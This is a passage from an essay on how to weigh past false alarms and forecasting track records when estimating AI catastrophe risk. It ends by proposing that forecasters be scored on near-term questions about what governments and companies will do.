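The opposite argument is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. AI has its own history of failed predictions. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. This record is a good reason to doubt a confident date, but it was a poor guide to the last few years, when forecasters who had learned to expect disappointment expected slower progress than occurred.

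Using past alarms properly requires counting them. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple method that estimates the chance that the next case is real as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *s* of *n* past cases were real. After 20 comparable warnings, all false, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. An estimate of 0.12% would require about 830 false warnings in a row. The rule is crude because it starts by treating every possible rate of true warnings as equally likely. Someone with good reason to think extinction very rare would start lower, but their low estimate would then come mostly from that starting point rather than from the false alarms.

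There is no agreed list of comparable warnings, either. Snow's prediction belongs on it because he was certain and wrong. The Y2K warnings are a doubtful case because people fixed the fault. A warning of a 10% risk isn't a false alarm just because the disaster didn't happen, since a 10% risk usually doesn't end in disaster. A list of warnings about human extinction can only include ones that haven't come true, because nobody would have survived to record one that had.

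Forecasters who try to catch most real threats will also raise many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with curves that roughly match tournament results. In these curves, superforecasters who caught 84% of real threats would also raise the alarm over half of the threats that weren't real, and ordinary forecasters would do so over two thirds of them. If five in every 100 possible threats were real, the superforecasters would raise about four true alarms and 47 false ones. An outsider could easily decide that they were useless, although they had caught most of the real threats.

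The history of false alarms therefore justifies asking what is different about AI and demanding more than a vivid story before acting, but it can't be used to answer that question.

### The record that nobody has kept

Neither inference draws on a record of how well forecasters predict what institutions will do. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may come from what people expect governments and companies to do, but the tournament's 38 resolved questions were mostly about technologies and weapons. Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and economic effects. The review of Kokotajlo's old predictions found that his political ones did worse than his technical ones, but it covers only one person.

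This gap is easier to fill than the others, because institutional questions resolve quickly and forecasters give them moderate but differing probabilities. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. A yes would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. Two independent questions like that would provide evidence of at least 20 to 1 if both favoured the same group. Waiting for disasters would take more than a hundred questions to distinguish a forecast of 0.38% from one of 3% with the same strength of evidence.

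A useful set of questions would cover each part of institutional capacity: whether a company reports an incident before outsiders discover it, whether two governments sign an agreement by a given date, and whether inspectors find that companies comply with a rule a year after it takes effect. Forecasters could also predict how long a company would pause after its next serious accident. The LEAP panel has made one forecast of this kind, giving even odds that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030.

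Forecasters who score well on such questions wouldn't necessarily be good at forecasting catastrophe. A legislature's behavior in an ordinary session is weak evidence of how it would act in a week when an AI system has escaped, just as benchmark results are weak evidence about a catastrophe. The median member of each group also didn't expect the answer about testing to change their forecast of catastrophe, so it might only show who understands Congress better. The groups would still disagree about how hard AI is to control.
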